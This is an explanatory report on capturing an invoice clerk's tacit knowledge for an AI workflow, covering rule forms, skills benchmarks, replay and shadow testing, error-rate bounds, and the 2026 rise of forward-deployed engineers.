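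It is particularly hard to tell which cue someone used when several occur together. Paul Hoffman gives the example of a judge who estimates people's intelligence from their school ratings and ignores their fathers' IQs, although the two are closely related. Regression can give the fathers' IQs a weight of zero if the data include the school ratings and the two sometimes differ. In the clerk's log, the haulier, the winter months and the line for fuel may always appear together, and then no method could separate them.

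Language models also add some variation. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) warns that different prompts can lead a model to very different outputs. When Cho and colleagues repeated the same extraction ten times, the content was generally consistent, but the wording, the order and sometimes the number of steps changed.

A firm can ask the model for several rules that fit the log, then look for an invoice on which the rules give different results. The log may already contain one from years ago. If not, somebody can make up the packaging supplier's €1,040 invoice and ask the clerk what they would do with it. This takes a minute, and the clerk doesn't have to explain the decision.

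The phone calls to the warehouse are harder, because the cue is missing from the log. Suppose the person who tends to guess works on Fridays. The model may find that the clerk often leaves this supplier's invoices unpaid on Fridays and propose that as a rule. That rule would predict the clerk's decisions quite well until the warehouse changed its rota. The model could find the real rule only if the firm started recording what the warehouse says, for example by having the clerk type the exact words next to each decision.

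## Turning captured knowledge into a tested workflow

Suppose the clerk's firm now has interview notes, screen recordings and several rules that a model proposed from the invoice log. Before an AI workflow can use any of this, somebody has to decide what form each piece of knowledge should take, then check the result against real invoices. Knowledge can be lost at either stage, but checking can also recover some, because the clerk may look at a decision and spot a problem they would never have thought to describe.

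### Five forms of captured knowledge

| Form | What it suits | Use in the clerk's job |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule in code | Exact conditions on data the system already holds | Working out how far an invoice is above the order |
| Written instructions for a model | Judgements that depend on context | Recognising a fuel charge, whatever the haulier calls it |
| Worked example | Style, and patterns that are easier to show than to describe | Writing to a supplier about missing parts |
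| Test case (a piece of work with an agreed right answer) | Checking the other forms | Confirming that the workflow holds a particular past invoice |
| Hand-over condition (when to pass a case to a person) | Know-how that nobody can state, or facts the workflow cannot see | Giving the clerk an invoice that needs a call to the warehouse |

Written instructions often take the form of a skill, which Anthropic compares to an onboarding guide for a new hire. A skill can include code and examples as well as text, so the firm can combine them within one job. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* recommends exact scripts where steps are fragile and must happen in a set order, and general directions where the right approach depends on context. The 2% limit belongs in code, because the same invoice should get the same answer every time. But the haulier may write "fuel surcharge" one year and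 "diesel supplement" the next, and a model can recognise both more easily than a programmer can list every possible phrase.

According to the same guide, examples convey style and level of detail more clearly than descriptions do. With a single example, as with a single recording, the model may copy details that don't matter. It is safer to supply several examples that differ in everything except the quality they are meant to show.

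Hand-over conditions are easy to forget because a person who meets something strange will usually ask a colleague without being told to, whereas a model will often carry on. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 paper on models that operate machines from written procedures, reports that when a procedure did not cover a situation, the models usually issued commands based on common sense, and these commands were not always right.

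### How much written instructions help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 87 tasks, with and without skills, which are instructions written by people. The tests covered 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, with three attempts at each task. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The rate rose from 19.1% to 33.3% in finance and economics, and from 40.5% to 53.0% in office work. Newer models would probably pass more of these tasks, but many of the failures happened after the agent had opened the right skill, so giving an agent instructions does not guarantee that it will follow them.

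In the three combinations where Li and colleagues had agents write their own skills, pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skill at all, partly because some of the instructions were wrong but stated with confidence. In the Work2Skill study, a model wrote skills from recordings of people, and those skills helped. So a model can write the skills, but it needs a source to work from.

Short and medium-length skills added about 20 points, while the most comprehensive documents added 0.7. Some of this gap may be due to the tasks, since each came with its own skills, but it is still a good reason not to paste a whole interview transcript into the workflow. Skills also lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, which Li and colleagues attribute to skills that prescribe one correct method without specifying when it applies. The line "fuel surcharges up to 6% are acceptable" also doesn't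 specify when it applies.

Pasting in the standard operating procedure has a different problem, because the procedure may leave steps unexplained. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a real clinic's procedure for registering patients. Two separate steps tell staff to verify the patient's insurance, but neither explains how, or why they should do it twice. The researchers, who work at Amazon, say this is common in industrial procedures. The clinic's staff probably know the answer, so somebody should ask them before a model follows the procedure.

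### The Siemens study

*How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs with Codified Human Expert Domain Knowledge?* (Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the few published attempts to turn expert interviews into a working agent. The agent, built at Siemens, draws charts from engineering simulations. The simulation software searches for the best design of, say, a car battery, and engineers need charts to see whether the search has settled on an answer and which design to choose.

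The researchers separately interviewed an expert in the simulation software and an expert in chart design, for 60 to 90 minutes each. The interviewers asked direct questions and gave the experts sample tasks to talk through.

The team wrote the simulation expert's rules as Python functions because they had a clear "if this, then that" structure. One rule, for example, was to check whether the search has settled before analysing anything else. The team put the chart expert's advice in the model's instructions, such as that a chart of the search's history should show no more than two variables, with a dashed line for any that has not settled.

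The team compared this agent with a model that could only retrieve manuals and code examples. Twelve evaluators scored both systems' charts on five tasks, from 0 to 3. The agent averaged 2.60 and the document-retrieval model 0.85. Both always produced valid code, so the difference was in what the charts showed. On one task, the document-retrieval model, which lacked the experts' rules, plotted 14 variables on a scale so wide that the chart was unreadable.

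This is a large difference, and the rules were not tied to one product, since the tasks covered batteries, electric motors and suspension arms. But the agent gained most on the history charts, for which the expert had given specific rules (3.00 against 0.42 in one case), and least on a chart comparing variables (2.00 against 1.17). The evaluators ranged from a simulation expert with 20 years' experience to a business economist with one year of Python. The researchers do not report whether the evaluators knew which system had drawn each chart. The paper describes the agent's results as expert-level but acknowledges that a human expert's chart was more insightful on one task and that the agent could not detect outliers.

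The study is also weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than its framing suggests. The experts stated clear rules when asked, so most of what they knew was the kind that Collins calls relational. The more useful finding came after the first version produced flawed, uninformative charts and the team went back for more rules about the most common chart types. The experts could state those rules too, but the team had to see bad charts to find out which ones were missing.

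### KUPAS MASTER

*KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a technical report from Shanghai Kupas Technology and Tongji University, describes a more elaborate method that the company sells as a platform. It starts from work records and interviews, and searches them for nine kinds of information:

- **Knowledge:** which facts the person used
- **Attention:** what they looked at first
- **Judgement:** what supported their interpretation
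- **Decision:** how they chose what to do
- **Association:** which earlier cases came to mind
- **Anticipation:** what they expected to happen
- **Monitoring:** when they felt they should check again
- **Habits:** which routines they repeat
- **Constraints:** what they must not do

Many of these would be familiar to anyone who has run a critical decision interview, which the report cites as a precedent. The platform sorts the results into six libraries: rules, constraints, best practices, negative examples (mistakes and their corrections), corner cases (unusual situations where a routine rule may fail), and skills.

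The most useful idea for the clerk's firm is a check that a rule has kept its conditions. Let *D*(*r*) be the set of situations in which rule *r* applies, meaning that all its prerequisites hold and none of its exclusions do. If *s* is the rule as the person stated it and *e* is the rule as the software extracted it, then

added situations = *D*(*e*) \ *D*(*s*)

lost situations = *D*(*s*) \ *D*(*e*)

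where *A* \ *B* means everything in *A* that is not in *B*. Both sets should be empty. A rule that allows fuel surcharges from any haulier adds situations that the clerk never approved. A rule that runs from December to February loses November. The check can't find a condition that the clerk never mentioned, though, because it compares the rule only with what the clerk said.

The platform also treats a condition as true, false or unknown. If a condition is unknown, the agent should ask for the missing fact and wait for an answer before acting on the rule, which is a sensible default for payments.

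To measure the results, the company chose 20 of its users at random, from fields such as accounting, healthcare and mediation, and turned their 1,576 files into 13,113 reusable items. It then tested three systems on 177 professional questions. A model on its own scored 70.6 out of 100, a model that could search the original files scored 79.8, and an agent with the six libraries scored 89.6.

A language model graded the answers, and the agent with the libraries beat the one with the original files on 176 of 177 questions. Such a uniform result could reflect a grader bias toward well-structured answers. The number of items a user had was almost unrelated to how much the libraries helped (correlation 0.07), which also fits that explanation but could instead mean that a few good rules are enough. The company didn't test its nine kinds of information against a simpler scheme, so there is no evidence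 that nine kinds work better than four.

It also did not measure whether the extracted rules were right. Its automated review passed 486 of 818 candidate items from eight of the users, and people had finished checking nine items.

### Replaying past cases

The firm can start testing with invoices the clerk has already processed. In a replay, the workflow receives these invoices without the clerk's decisions, and someone then compares its decisions with the clerk's. Anthropic recommends writing test cases before long instructions. The firm would first run the model without a skill, note where it fails, and write only enough instructions to fix those failures.

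A replay must give the workflow only the information the clerk had at the time, so if the warehouse corrected a goods receipt a week after the payment, the replay needs the uncorrected version. The firm should also use invoices that nobody used to write the rules, or the test will mostly measure how well the workflow reproduces known answers. Because a model may answer differently on another day, the firm should replay each important case several times.

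Anthropic advises people who write tests to mirror the real mix of work, include edge cases, and prefer many automatically graded questions to a few graded by hand. Invoices suit automatic grading well because a computer can check whether the answer is "pay" or "hold". But the clerk's past decision is not always right, so when the workflow's answer differs from it, the clerk may have made the mistake.

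### Why disagreements reveal missing knowledge

Suppose the firm runs last year's 3,600 invoices through the workflow, and its decisions differ from the clerk's on 36. One of these is a January invoice from the haulier for €2,730 against an order of €2,600. The clerk had held it, but the workflow approved it because it is 5% over the order and the rule from the interviews allows this haulier up to 6% in winter.

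Somebody shows the clerk the invoice without either answer and asks what they would do. The clerk would hold it. Somebody then asks how it differs from another January invoice that the clerk paid at 5% over. The clerk checks the lines and says the extra charge is for waiting time, not fuel.

The clerk had mentioned in the interview that the fuel charge was on a separate line, but the resulting rule had only three conditions: the haulier, the winter months and the 6% ceiling. Nobody noticed the omission, because the extra charge on nearly every winter invoice was for fuel.

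A replay finds the invoices where the stated rules and the actual decisions differ, whereas an interviewer can ask only about what they or the clerk happen to think of. The clerk can then compare a particular invoice with a similar one, which is much easier than listing every condition on a rule. Going through 36 invoices takes an afternoon, most of it spent on cases where something is missing or wrong. Feigenbaum's group used much the same method when they showed the lung physiologist the wrong diagnoses that followed from his own rules.

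People can also find gaps by reviewing a draft. In *Automating Domain-Driven Design* (Eisenreich, Jusic and Wagner, 2026), three models planned the redesign of a company's file-transfer software from its written requirements. The company's experts reviewed the models' lists of business events and noticed that some were missing, including ones that "we deal with constantly in operations". The early drafts were useful, but small errors built up from step to step and made the last two of the five steps impractical. So it makes sense for the clerk to correct the rules before anyone builds the rest of the workflow on them.

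This method can't detect when the clerk and the workflow reach the same answer for different reasons. The firm still needs invented invoices to distinguish between rules that fit the same past decisions, and another way to find out about phone calls that were never logged.

### Shadow runs and limited release

In a shadow run, the workflow handles live invoices but pays nothing. The clerk does the job as usual, and the firm compares the workflow's answers with the clerk's. This tests cases that a replay can't, such as a supplier's new invoice format or a document that arrives late. It also lets the firm ask the clerk about a disagreement on the same day, while the clerk still remembers what the warehouse said.

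As with an avatar's guesses, the clerk should decide before seeing the workflow's answer. Otherwise the two may agree more often even if the workflow has not improved. If the run does not include a winter, the firm should add invoices from past winters to test the surcharge.

After that, the workflow can start making payments within limits. For instance, it might pay only invoices under €1,000 that match both the order and the goods receipt, and leave the rest to the clerk. The firm can raise the limit if the results are good. Somebody should be able to stop the workflow at once, and somebody should check a random sample of the payments, because complaints will not reveal every mistake.

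When a mistake turns up, the firm should fix it and keep the invoice as a test case. *AI Evals*, a guide to testing AI products, recommends turning important failures from real use into targeted tests and running them again after each change. The firm can then see whether a new rule for waiting time has broken the old one for fuel.

### What 300 clean cases prove

Suppose the workflow gets *n* independent invoices right and none wrong. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set that chance to 5%:

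(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, which is about 3/*n*. This is the upper 95% bound on the error rate.

| Invoices with no errors | The error rate could still be | Errors in a month of 300 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 30 |
| 100 | 3% | 9 |
| 300 | 1% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3 |

So a month of 300 invoices with no errors is still consistent with a rate of three errors a month. One error would raise the upper bound on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

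These figures assume that the test invoices resemble future ones and are independent of one another. Forty invoices from the haulier that all pass because of the same rule provide less evidence than 40 independent tests. If the firm changes the workflow to fix a failure, the invoice that exposed it no longer counts as new evidence, and the firm needs fresh invoices to re-estimate the error rate.

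Rare exceptions need their own test cases. A month's invoices may include no example of an exception that affects one in 200, so a workflow that always gets it wrong could still show no errors that month. To show that the workflow gets the exception wrong no more than 10% of the time, the firm would need about 30 examples with no errors. Collecting those from new invoices would take 20 months (6,000 invoices), so it is quicker to search the log for past examples and have the clerk help invent the rest. The firm should report the results of these tests separately, because combining them with the routine tests would distort the overall error rate.

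### When the work or the people change

A workflow that passes every test today can become wrong when fuel prices fall, a supplier changes its name, or the buyer negotiates a new ceiling. In the *KUPAS MASTER* design, each rule has a status, from candidate to retired. The platform records which skills depend on each rule, so that people know what to retest when it changes. The platform also keeps the old versions. A small firm could do much of this with a spreadsheet that lists each rule's purpose, owner and next review date.

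The review date should stay in the spreadsheet. Anthropic advises against instructions such as "before August, do this; after August, do that", because they go out of date. It suggests putting only the current method in the main text and moving old methods to a separate section.

The model and the program it runs in will change too. In Li and colleagues' tests, skills raised the pass rate of the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, by 18.2 points in one program and 11.1 in another. The firm should rerun its test cases whenever it changes the model or the program. If it also changes the test cases, it cannot compare the new score with the old one. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which tests a method for improving skills automatically, cannot compare its scores with those of earlier studies because SkillsBench has since replaced some tasks and altered others.

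A firm that adds a skill for every exception and never removes any could make its workflow worse. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, a 2026 study of 84 SkillsBench tasks, found that agents performed substantially worse when they had to choose the useful skills themselves, including when irrelevant skills were mixed in.

The hardest part of upkeep may be keeping someone who can tell when the workflow is wrong. The clerk may leave, or may stay but see only the invoices the workflow hands over and gradually lose their sense of what a normal invoice looks like. The log also becomes less useful for inferring the clerk's rules, because it fills up with the workflow's own decisions.

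One remedy is to have the clerk keep deciding a random 15 invoices a month without seeing the workflow's answers. This keeps the clerk in practice and gives the firm 180 new test cases a year. If the workflow got all of them right, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 1.7%. The firm would be paying for work the workflow could do, so a manager might well cut this first. A second person should also learn the job this way before the clerk leaves.

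### The clerk's invoices

After the replay, the firm changes the surcharge rule. The workflow may pay this haulier's invoices from November to February at up to 6% over the order if a fuel charge accounts for the whole difference. Any other invoice more than 2% over goes on hold. A model reads the invoice lines to identify fuel charges, and ordinary code does the arithmetic and checks the supplier and the date. The buyer, who agreed the ceiling, reviews it every October.

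The January invoice for €2,730 becomes a test case. The order was for €2,600, and the extra €130 was for waiting time. The right answer is to hold the invoice.

The hand-over condition covers the supplier that often delivers too few parts. If the warehouse hasn't entered a quantity and the name of the person who counted it, the workflow passes the invoice to the clerk before paying. The clerk then rings the warehouse as before, because nobody has found a way to write down how the clerk tells a real count from a guess.

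## Why companies send engineers to do this work

The clerk's workflow works best when the warehouse staff enter a quantity and the name of whoever counted it. But they don't report to the accounts department, and the extra entry gives them more work while reducing someone else's. An interview or a recording won't change that, so somebody has to go to the warehouse and talk to them about it.

AI companies increasingly send forward-deployed engineers to do this work. These are software engineers who work inside a customer's organisation to build and fit a system there. The data-software company Palantir coined the title in 2011 for its solutions and integration engineers, according to *Forward deployed engineers* (Nazarova, 2026). *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) reports that Palantir had more of them than other software engineers until 2016.

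### From the first visit to the hand-over

Varick Agents, a start-up that automates whole departments of large companies, begins with an audit, which its chief executive, Vasuman Moza, describes in AI Engineer's talk *The next bottleneck in enterprise AI is understanding the work* (2026). Several engineers join one department. In finance, they interview the lead for each process, including accounts payable (the clerk's area), accounts receivable, billing and financial planning. They ask how the work normally runs and, more importantly, what happens when it goes wrong.

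In Moza's example, Sarah in accounts payable handles most invoices herself. When one doesn't match its purchase order, she sends it to Chris, who takes four days to sort it out. Moza says a company's documents usually cover the normal process and perhaps an edge case or two, so an agent built from them might omit Chris's part of the work.

The engineers then redesign the process. If it has eight steps, an agent might do four alone and three with a person involved. A person still does the remaining step, because the risk is too high or an agent would add little. Moza warns against changing too much at once, since somebody used to 11 steps may be taken aback to find only one. Finally, the engineers build the agents on top of the customer's existing software. One client had spent $5 million and five years moving to NetSuite, an accounting system, and would not have listened to anyone who suggested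 moving again.

Asteroid works on narrower tasks, using agents that fill in forms on websites. In *David Mlcoch, co-founder & CEO of Asteroid, on browser automation*, Asplund interviews its chief executive about insurance quotes. A quote form might have 150 questions, and answering yes to one can bring up several more. The customer's details don't answer all of them, so the broker fills in the rest from experience.

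When an insurer asks Asteroid to automate the work of 30 brokers, the easiest way to start is for the brokers to record themselves doing the job and explaining it. Asteroid also collects any written procedures, which are sometimes out of date. It then builds an agent and asks the customer over Slack to try it. If the customer replies that the agent worked but left something out of one box, Asteroid changes the instructions and the customer tries again. Mlcoch says that the models work, but somebody has to tell them how they should work. He calls this "a specification problem" and says forward-deployed engineers are there to solve it.

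Much of the job is deploying the product, which has little to do with employees' know-how. Nazarova, whose company sells this service, describes engineers moving a product onto a cloud system the customer allows, connecting it to other tools and getting it through a security review. They also agree on tests with the customer and release the agent once it passes.

At the end, the engineers hand the system over to the customer. In Amazon's description, the customer's own engineers first observe, then help build the system, then run it alone. They keep the documentation and a knowledge graph, a map of the business's data and rules that agents can consult. The clerk's firm may have no engineers to take over, so before the visiting engineers leave, they would need to show someone there how to change the surcharge ceiling when the buyer reviews it in October.

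### The money committed in 2026

Four large providers announced organisations for this work within about two months.

On 11 May, OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company with more than $4 billion of initial investment (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI owns most of it, in partnership with 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators. It agreed at the same time to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists, and has since agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, for an undisclosed price. According to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*, the second deal would bring the number of engineers into the hundreds.

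A week before OpenAI's launch, Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) announced a venture for mid-sized customers, such as community banks and regional health systems, that lack the staff to do this work themselves. In its example, engineers talk with clinicians, who know what takes up time in a shift, and build tools around what they learn. Hellman & Friedman (2026), one of the investors, announced the venture's launch on 15 July as Ode with Anthropic. Its core is made up of Fractional AI, a company the venture had bought, and engineers from Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic-, Blackstone-backed AI services firm acquires Fractional AI* (2026) reports that the founders committed $1.5 billion.

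Amazon's cloud business, AWS, committed $1 billion to an organisation that Amazon says will place "thousands" of engineers with customers. Quartz (2026) reports that each client will host about five or six engineers for roughly 45 days at a time. Microsoft announced $2.5 billion for its new Frontier Company and the largest workforce, 6,000 industry and engineering experts.

The four sums add up to about $9 billion, the total given in Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* (2026). Not all of this money is for engineers. OpenAI will also use its money to buy companies, and the AWS figure includes credits and marketing funds, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026). Foley writes in *Microsoft Launches Its Own Forward Deployed Engineering Unit, the ‘Frontier Company’*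 (2026) that it isn't clear whether Microsoft's money is new or comes from its existing consulting budget.

### Two AI projects at a fashion company

Independent studies of how developers get know-how from employees are much rarer than announcements. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, by Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, reports a four-year study of a team of AI developers at a large fashion company, which it calls Weave. The developers were employees, but they belonged to a separate unit and, much like a visiting engineer, could not order anyone in other departments to help them.

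Their first project was to improve how Weave divided about 5,000 products a week among some 180 stores. The head of supply chain explained that employees called allocators made these decisions. The allocators' boss emailed them to offer the developers times for interviews. They did, and they kept asking how the project was going and suggesting what the tool should do.

The developers then used the same approach on staff scheduling in the stores. This time nobody could introduce them to all the store managers, who worked under 36 district managers. The developers chose nine stores and eventually reached the managers of five. On one visit they waited for nearly half an hour, then met only an assistant manager.

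| | Stock allocation | Staff scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the decision | Ten allocators with one boss | About 180 store managers, with finance and district managers also claiming a say |
| Its place in their job | The main task | One of many tasks |
| How they do it | Much the same way | Differently, depending on the store's size, its customers and the manager's experience |
| What the developers built | Better sales forecasts | A tool for setting each store's payroll target |
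| Result | In use by all allocators by early 2022 | No effect in a trial at 20 stores, and dropped in November 2023 |

Narayanan and colleagues conclude that developers make more progress when one group clearly controls a task, cares about it and does it consistently. The same developers used the same methods on both projects, so their skill can't easily explain the difference in results. But these were only two projects at one company, and scheduling in 180 stores may be the harder problem.

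In the successful project, the allocators often overrode the software's sales forecasts. When a developer asked one of them how he decided when to do this, he said, "It's a feeling you get after doing this for a while." The developers never wrote this tacit knowledge down. They noticed that all the allocators complained about poor forecasts, so they gave the software a better forecasting model and kept the same screen. The feeling then mattered less, and by the end of 2023 Weave employed about half as many allocators.

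### Do engineers earn more trust?

People may tell more to someone who has already helped them. In AI Engineer's *Forward-deployed engineering*, Vinoo Ganesh, who worked on a Palantir scheme that sent product engineers out to customers, recalls that a small fix could earn enough trust for them to look into a harder problem. For example, if the engineer spends the first morning repairing a search box that has annoyed the clerk for years, the clerk may be more willing to mention the invoices paid at 5% over.

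But this is one person's memory, and the allocators had other reasons to cooperate. Their boss had told them to, and they expected the tool to change their main task. A visiting engineer also works for a company that earns money by automating jobs, and the clerk will know this. There is only weak evidence that people are more candid with either an AI interviewer or an engineer.

### Noticing what nobody mentioned

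The case for sending somebody is stronger here. Ganesh says you can't work out from an introductory call how a particular company closes its books. At Weave, the finance managers believed some stores spent too much on staff because the store managers lacked skill. The developers found another explanation when they talked to the store managers and watched them work.

Finance had given the managers a spreadsheet that calculated the most staff hours they could schedule. One manager admitted entering made-up numbers until it showed the required result. Another had scheduled 2,116 hours in a week when the maximum was 1,814. Managers also gave their most senior staff a full 40 hours even when the contract allowed fewer, because they were afraid of losing those employees' goodwill, a reason that a log of scheduled hours would not have shown.

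Forrester reports that the ride-hailing company Uber similarly sent 30 engineers to sit with its own finance, legal and HR departments for two weeks at a stretch, because its technology chief thought process diagrams and documents were not enough. Preparing one type of financial report then took 10 minutes instead of two days. But nobody tried automating the same report from recordings, so it isn't possible to say how much the two weeks of watching contributed.

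At the clerk's firm, an engineer could follow a delivery from the lorry to the accounts system. Suppose the warehouse marks parts as "received" when the driver hands over the paperwork, but the accounts department thinks "received" means that somebody has counted them. Neither department would think to mention this, since each believes the meaning is obvious. An avatar watching the clerk's screen would miss the difference, because the screen would show only the word.

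Engineers who watch the work in person still need to ask questions. The AI Engineer guide gives the example of a reviewer who opens a source record before signing a report. An engineer who sees this doesn't know whether the reviewer distrusted the report, needed a missing detail or was following a rule that requires the check. Without asking, the engineer could guess wrong, just as a model could.

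### Settling arguments between departments

Moza says each process lead at a customer has different priorities and pulls the engineers in a different direction. Handling these conflicts is part of the job. *Amazon's AWS commits $1 billion toward new unit for embedded AI engineers* (Bensinger, 2026) describes engineers who "navigate internal politics" as well as write software.

The scheduling project at Weave shows that understanding what people want does not always settle what to build. Finance wanted to limit payroll as a share of sales, district managers wanted staffing to follow the number of customers coming through the door, and store managers wanted to keep their senior staff happy. After nearly a year of work, the developers understood all three positions but could not reconcile them. Under pressure to finish, they chose finance's idea, largely because finance had been the most involved,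 and store managers mostly ignored the result.

So people on site can discover a disagreement without being able to end it. An AI interviewer that spoke to all three groups might have discovered it too, and sooner, but a person can bring everyone together and press for a decision. Suppose the clerk's manager wants to enforce the 2% limit, while the buyer fears that holding invoices will drive the haulier away. An engineer can meet with both of them and go over last winter's invoices. If they still disagree, their boss has to choose.

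### Authority to change how people work

A forward-deployed engineer rarely has any authority over the customer's staff and relies on the authority of whoever invited them. OpenAI says its engineers will work with the customer's leadership and operating teams to choose which workflows to automate, so they may arrive with more support than the in-house team at Weave had. But the buyer can't always help, and may hold none of the three roles the AI Engineer guide distinguishes: the operator who does the work, the process owner who answers for the result, and the system owner who can grant access to the records.

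Narayanan and colleagues suggest giving developers some formal authority, for example by setting a deadline for experts to answer their meeting requests, or appointing a project manager with some authority over the experts. Either would also work for in-house staff, and a manager can also tell employees to spend 20 minutes with an AI interviewer. The need for authority is therefore a reason to have a senior sponsor, whether a person or an AI does the interviewing.

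It matters more when the best solution is to change the work itself. An engineer with the operations director's support could get the warehouse to count the parts before marking them as received, instead of trying to capture how the clerk spots a guess. The clerk would then have far fewer guesses to spot. Weave's developers did something similar when they improved the forecasts and didn't try to capture the allocators' feeling. An elicitation tool that only records the present process is unlikely to lead a firm to that kind of solution.

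### Learning by building and failing

A first set of instructions is seldom enough, as Asteroid's repeated trials show. The broker sees a mistake and supplies a rule that was missing from the recording, as with the bad charts at Siemens.

But most of this can happen remotely. Asteroid's customers run the agent themselves and report back by message. They need a quick response from somebody who can change the agent, and that person could be anywhere. Sitting beside the clerk would help mainly with mistakes that go unreported, such as a wrong supplier name that the clerk corrects each morning because it isn't worth a message.

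### Is it just consulting?

Many of these jobs existed before under other names. Foley's sources describe the Frontier Company as a make-over of Microsoft's existing consulting and customer-support engineering groups. The AI Engineer guide traces similar work to Intel in the 1970s, when its engineers helped customers design products around microprocessors. Neely (2026), in *Forward-deployed engineers expose the services core of AI (McKinsey)*, summarises an article in which the consulting firm McKinsey concedes that the line between the role and traditional consulting is blurry. (McKinsey is also an investor in OpenAI's Deployment Company.)

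Companies can be tempted to just give existing staff the title of forward deployed engineer (FDE). Haranas (2026), in *AWS Star Caylent’s FDE Push Drives Millions In AI ROI*, quotes the head of Caylent, an AWS partner that sells FDE services, saying that the easy thing is to "slap an FDE title on this person".

Supporters reply that these engineers stay until the system works, whereas a consultant may leave after making recommendations. AWS also charges a fixed price for results instead of billing by the hour. When engineers do stay, the difference matters, because an engineer who has to make the workflow run will discover missing rules that a consultant could leave out of a written recommendation. The job title doesn't guarantee that they will stay, so a customer should ask who will build the system and how long they will stay to correct it.

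### Temporary help, or a permanent job?

Forrester calls the engineers "training wheels". It says customers need them now because almost none can do this work alone, but should eventually employ their own, as Uber does. AWS likewise promises to leave customers self-sufficient.

This makes sense for a company the size of Uber. A firm with one accounts clerk won't hire its own engineer, yet its know-how will keep changing. When the haulier adds a charge or the warehouse gets a new manager, somebody will have to find out how that affects the workflow. The firm could pay for another visit each time, but it would be cheaper to have the clerk and the buyer keep the rules up to date. They can only do that if the engineers wrote the rules in language they can both read.

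### Cost and the shortage of people

Moza says it is very hard to find people who are both excellent engineers and good at drawing information out of a customer. Companies usually train consultants in engineering or engineers in dealing with clients. Nazarova says hiring takes months.

OpenAI's partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. If Tomoro's 150 people worked in groups of five for 45 days at a time, as AWS plans to, they could serve 30 businesses at once and would need roughly eight years to visit all 2,000 once. The purchase of Northslope will help, but many businesses have more than one department to visit.

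The cost per job is also high. Microsoft's $2.5 billion comes to about $417,000 for each of its 6,000 experts. Microsoft doesn't say what period the money covers, but if it were one year, a single expert would cost about $51,000 for 45 days. The clerk handles 3,600 invoices a year, so the visit would add about $14 to each invoice in the first year. Hardly any firm would pay that to automate one clerk's work. This is one reason to take on a whole department, as Varick does, or a task that hundreds of people do in the same way.

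### Dependence on one supplier

Forrester warns that leaving a supplier's platform costs more as a company accumulates more data, workflows and know-how on it. Lane Shelton, an adviser quoted by Foley, thinks this lock-in is Microsoft's business plan. He compares Microsoft's free deployment work to the cost of winning a customer, which Microsoft recovers when the customer later spends money on AI services. He says the engineers are designing the customer's systems around Microsoft's product roadmap.

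Microsoft says that customers can choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and that it won't train models on customers' data in ways that erode what sets those customers apart. Being able to switch models is useful, but it doesn't make the underlying platform easy to change. Similarly, AWS puts the knowledge graph in the customer's own account, but the account is still with AWS.

A smaller supplier can cause a different problem. Nazarova points out that an outside firm may leave without passing on its methods, so the customer has a working system but doesn't know how to build the next one. The simplest way for the customer to guard against both problems is to keep the rules, the reasons for them and the test cases in ordinary files. The clerk's surcharge rule fits in a paragraph, and the customer can test any supplier's workflow with the January invoice that includes the charge for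 waiting time.

### Software that does part of the engineer's job

Varick is also building an agent to help its own engineers. JD Pruitt, its head of engineering, says the engineers were exhausted by clients' emails. They would upload about 150 pages of documents to Claude, wait two minutes and get a long-winded, incorrect analysis.

The new tool has three parts. The first reads meeting notes, documents and slides, and answers questions such as who is responsible for a process, or whether "Sarah" in an email is the person whose name is spelled differently on Slack. The second works alongside the engineer building a workflow and points out forgotten exceptions. The third would make small changes by itself when a client asks for them by email, but Varick hasn't reached that stage.

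The software uses a graph that records which steps depend on others, so that, for example, nobody has to deal with a request before two colleagues have approved it. Varick trains open models to search the graph and to write shorter summaries that keep the details clients care about. Varick hasn't published test results. Pruitt wants to leave the engineers more time for interviews, so for now the software takes over only the paperwork around elicitation.

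Asteroid has automated more of the building with Astro, an agent that creates other agents and writes their scripts as it goes (Tan, *Asteroid*). If building comes to take very little work, the main work remaining will be finding out what to build. An AI interviewer can do some of that too, which would leave human engineers mainly with visits to the warehouse and meetings between departments that disagree.

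### High demand is not proof of better elicitation

Companies are paying for forward-deployed engineers. Nazarova counts more than 7,300 US job advertisements for them in the first nine months of 2026. Caylent has 125 and expects the role to fit about a third of its staff within a year. Suppliers evidently expect the work to be profitable, but customers are also buying integration, security work and somebody to call when the system breaks. They might want those services even if software were better at finding out how employees work.

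Suppliers benefit from sending engineers because they get customers using the product and bring back ideas for improving it. Forrester mentions an agreement under which engineers at Tata Consultancy Services will contribute reusable skills to Anthropic's Claude Code, starting with insurance claims and lending advice. Sending engineers could therefore be profitable for the supplier even if they were no better at elicitation than a recorder and an AI interviewer.

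The results that suppliers quote don't prove that engineers are best suited to this work. Moza says that automating one function, such as accounts payable, might return 5% to 10%, while Varick's department-wide projects return 25%, 50% or 75%. He doesn't define the return or say what period it covers. He also cites a claim that 95% of generative AI pilots fail to reach production, but the AI Engineer write-up of the talk cautions that the likely source treats reaching production and earning a return as separate measures. Even if the failure rate is high, that would show only that companies need help, which people other than engineers might be better placed to give.

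None of these suppliers reports a controlled comparison between engineers and automated capture, and Narayanan and colleagues did not make one. The nearest evidence is the Uniphore benchmark, in which human builders drew more information out of a simulated business user than the best model did. This suggests that humans are better at questioning, but the benchmark didn't test most of the reasons for sending an engineer, such as visiting a warehouse or persuading a boss.

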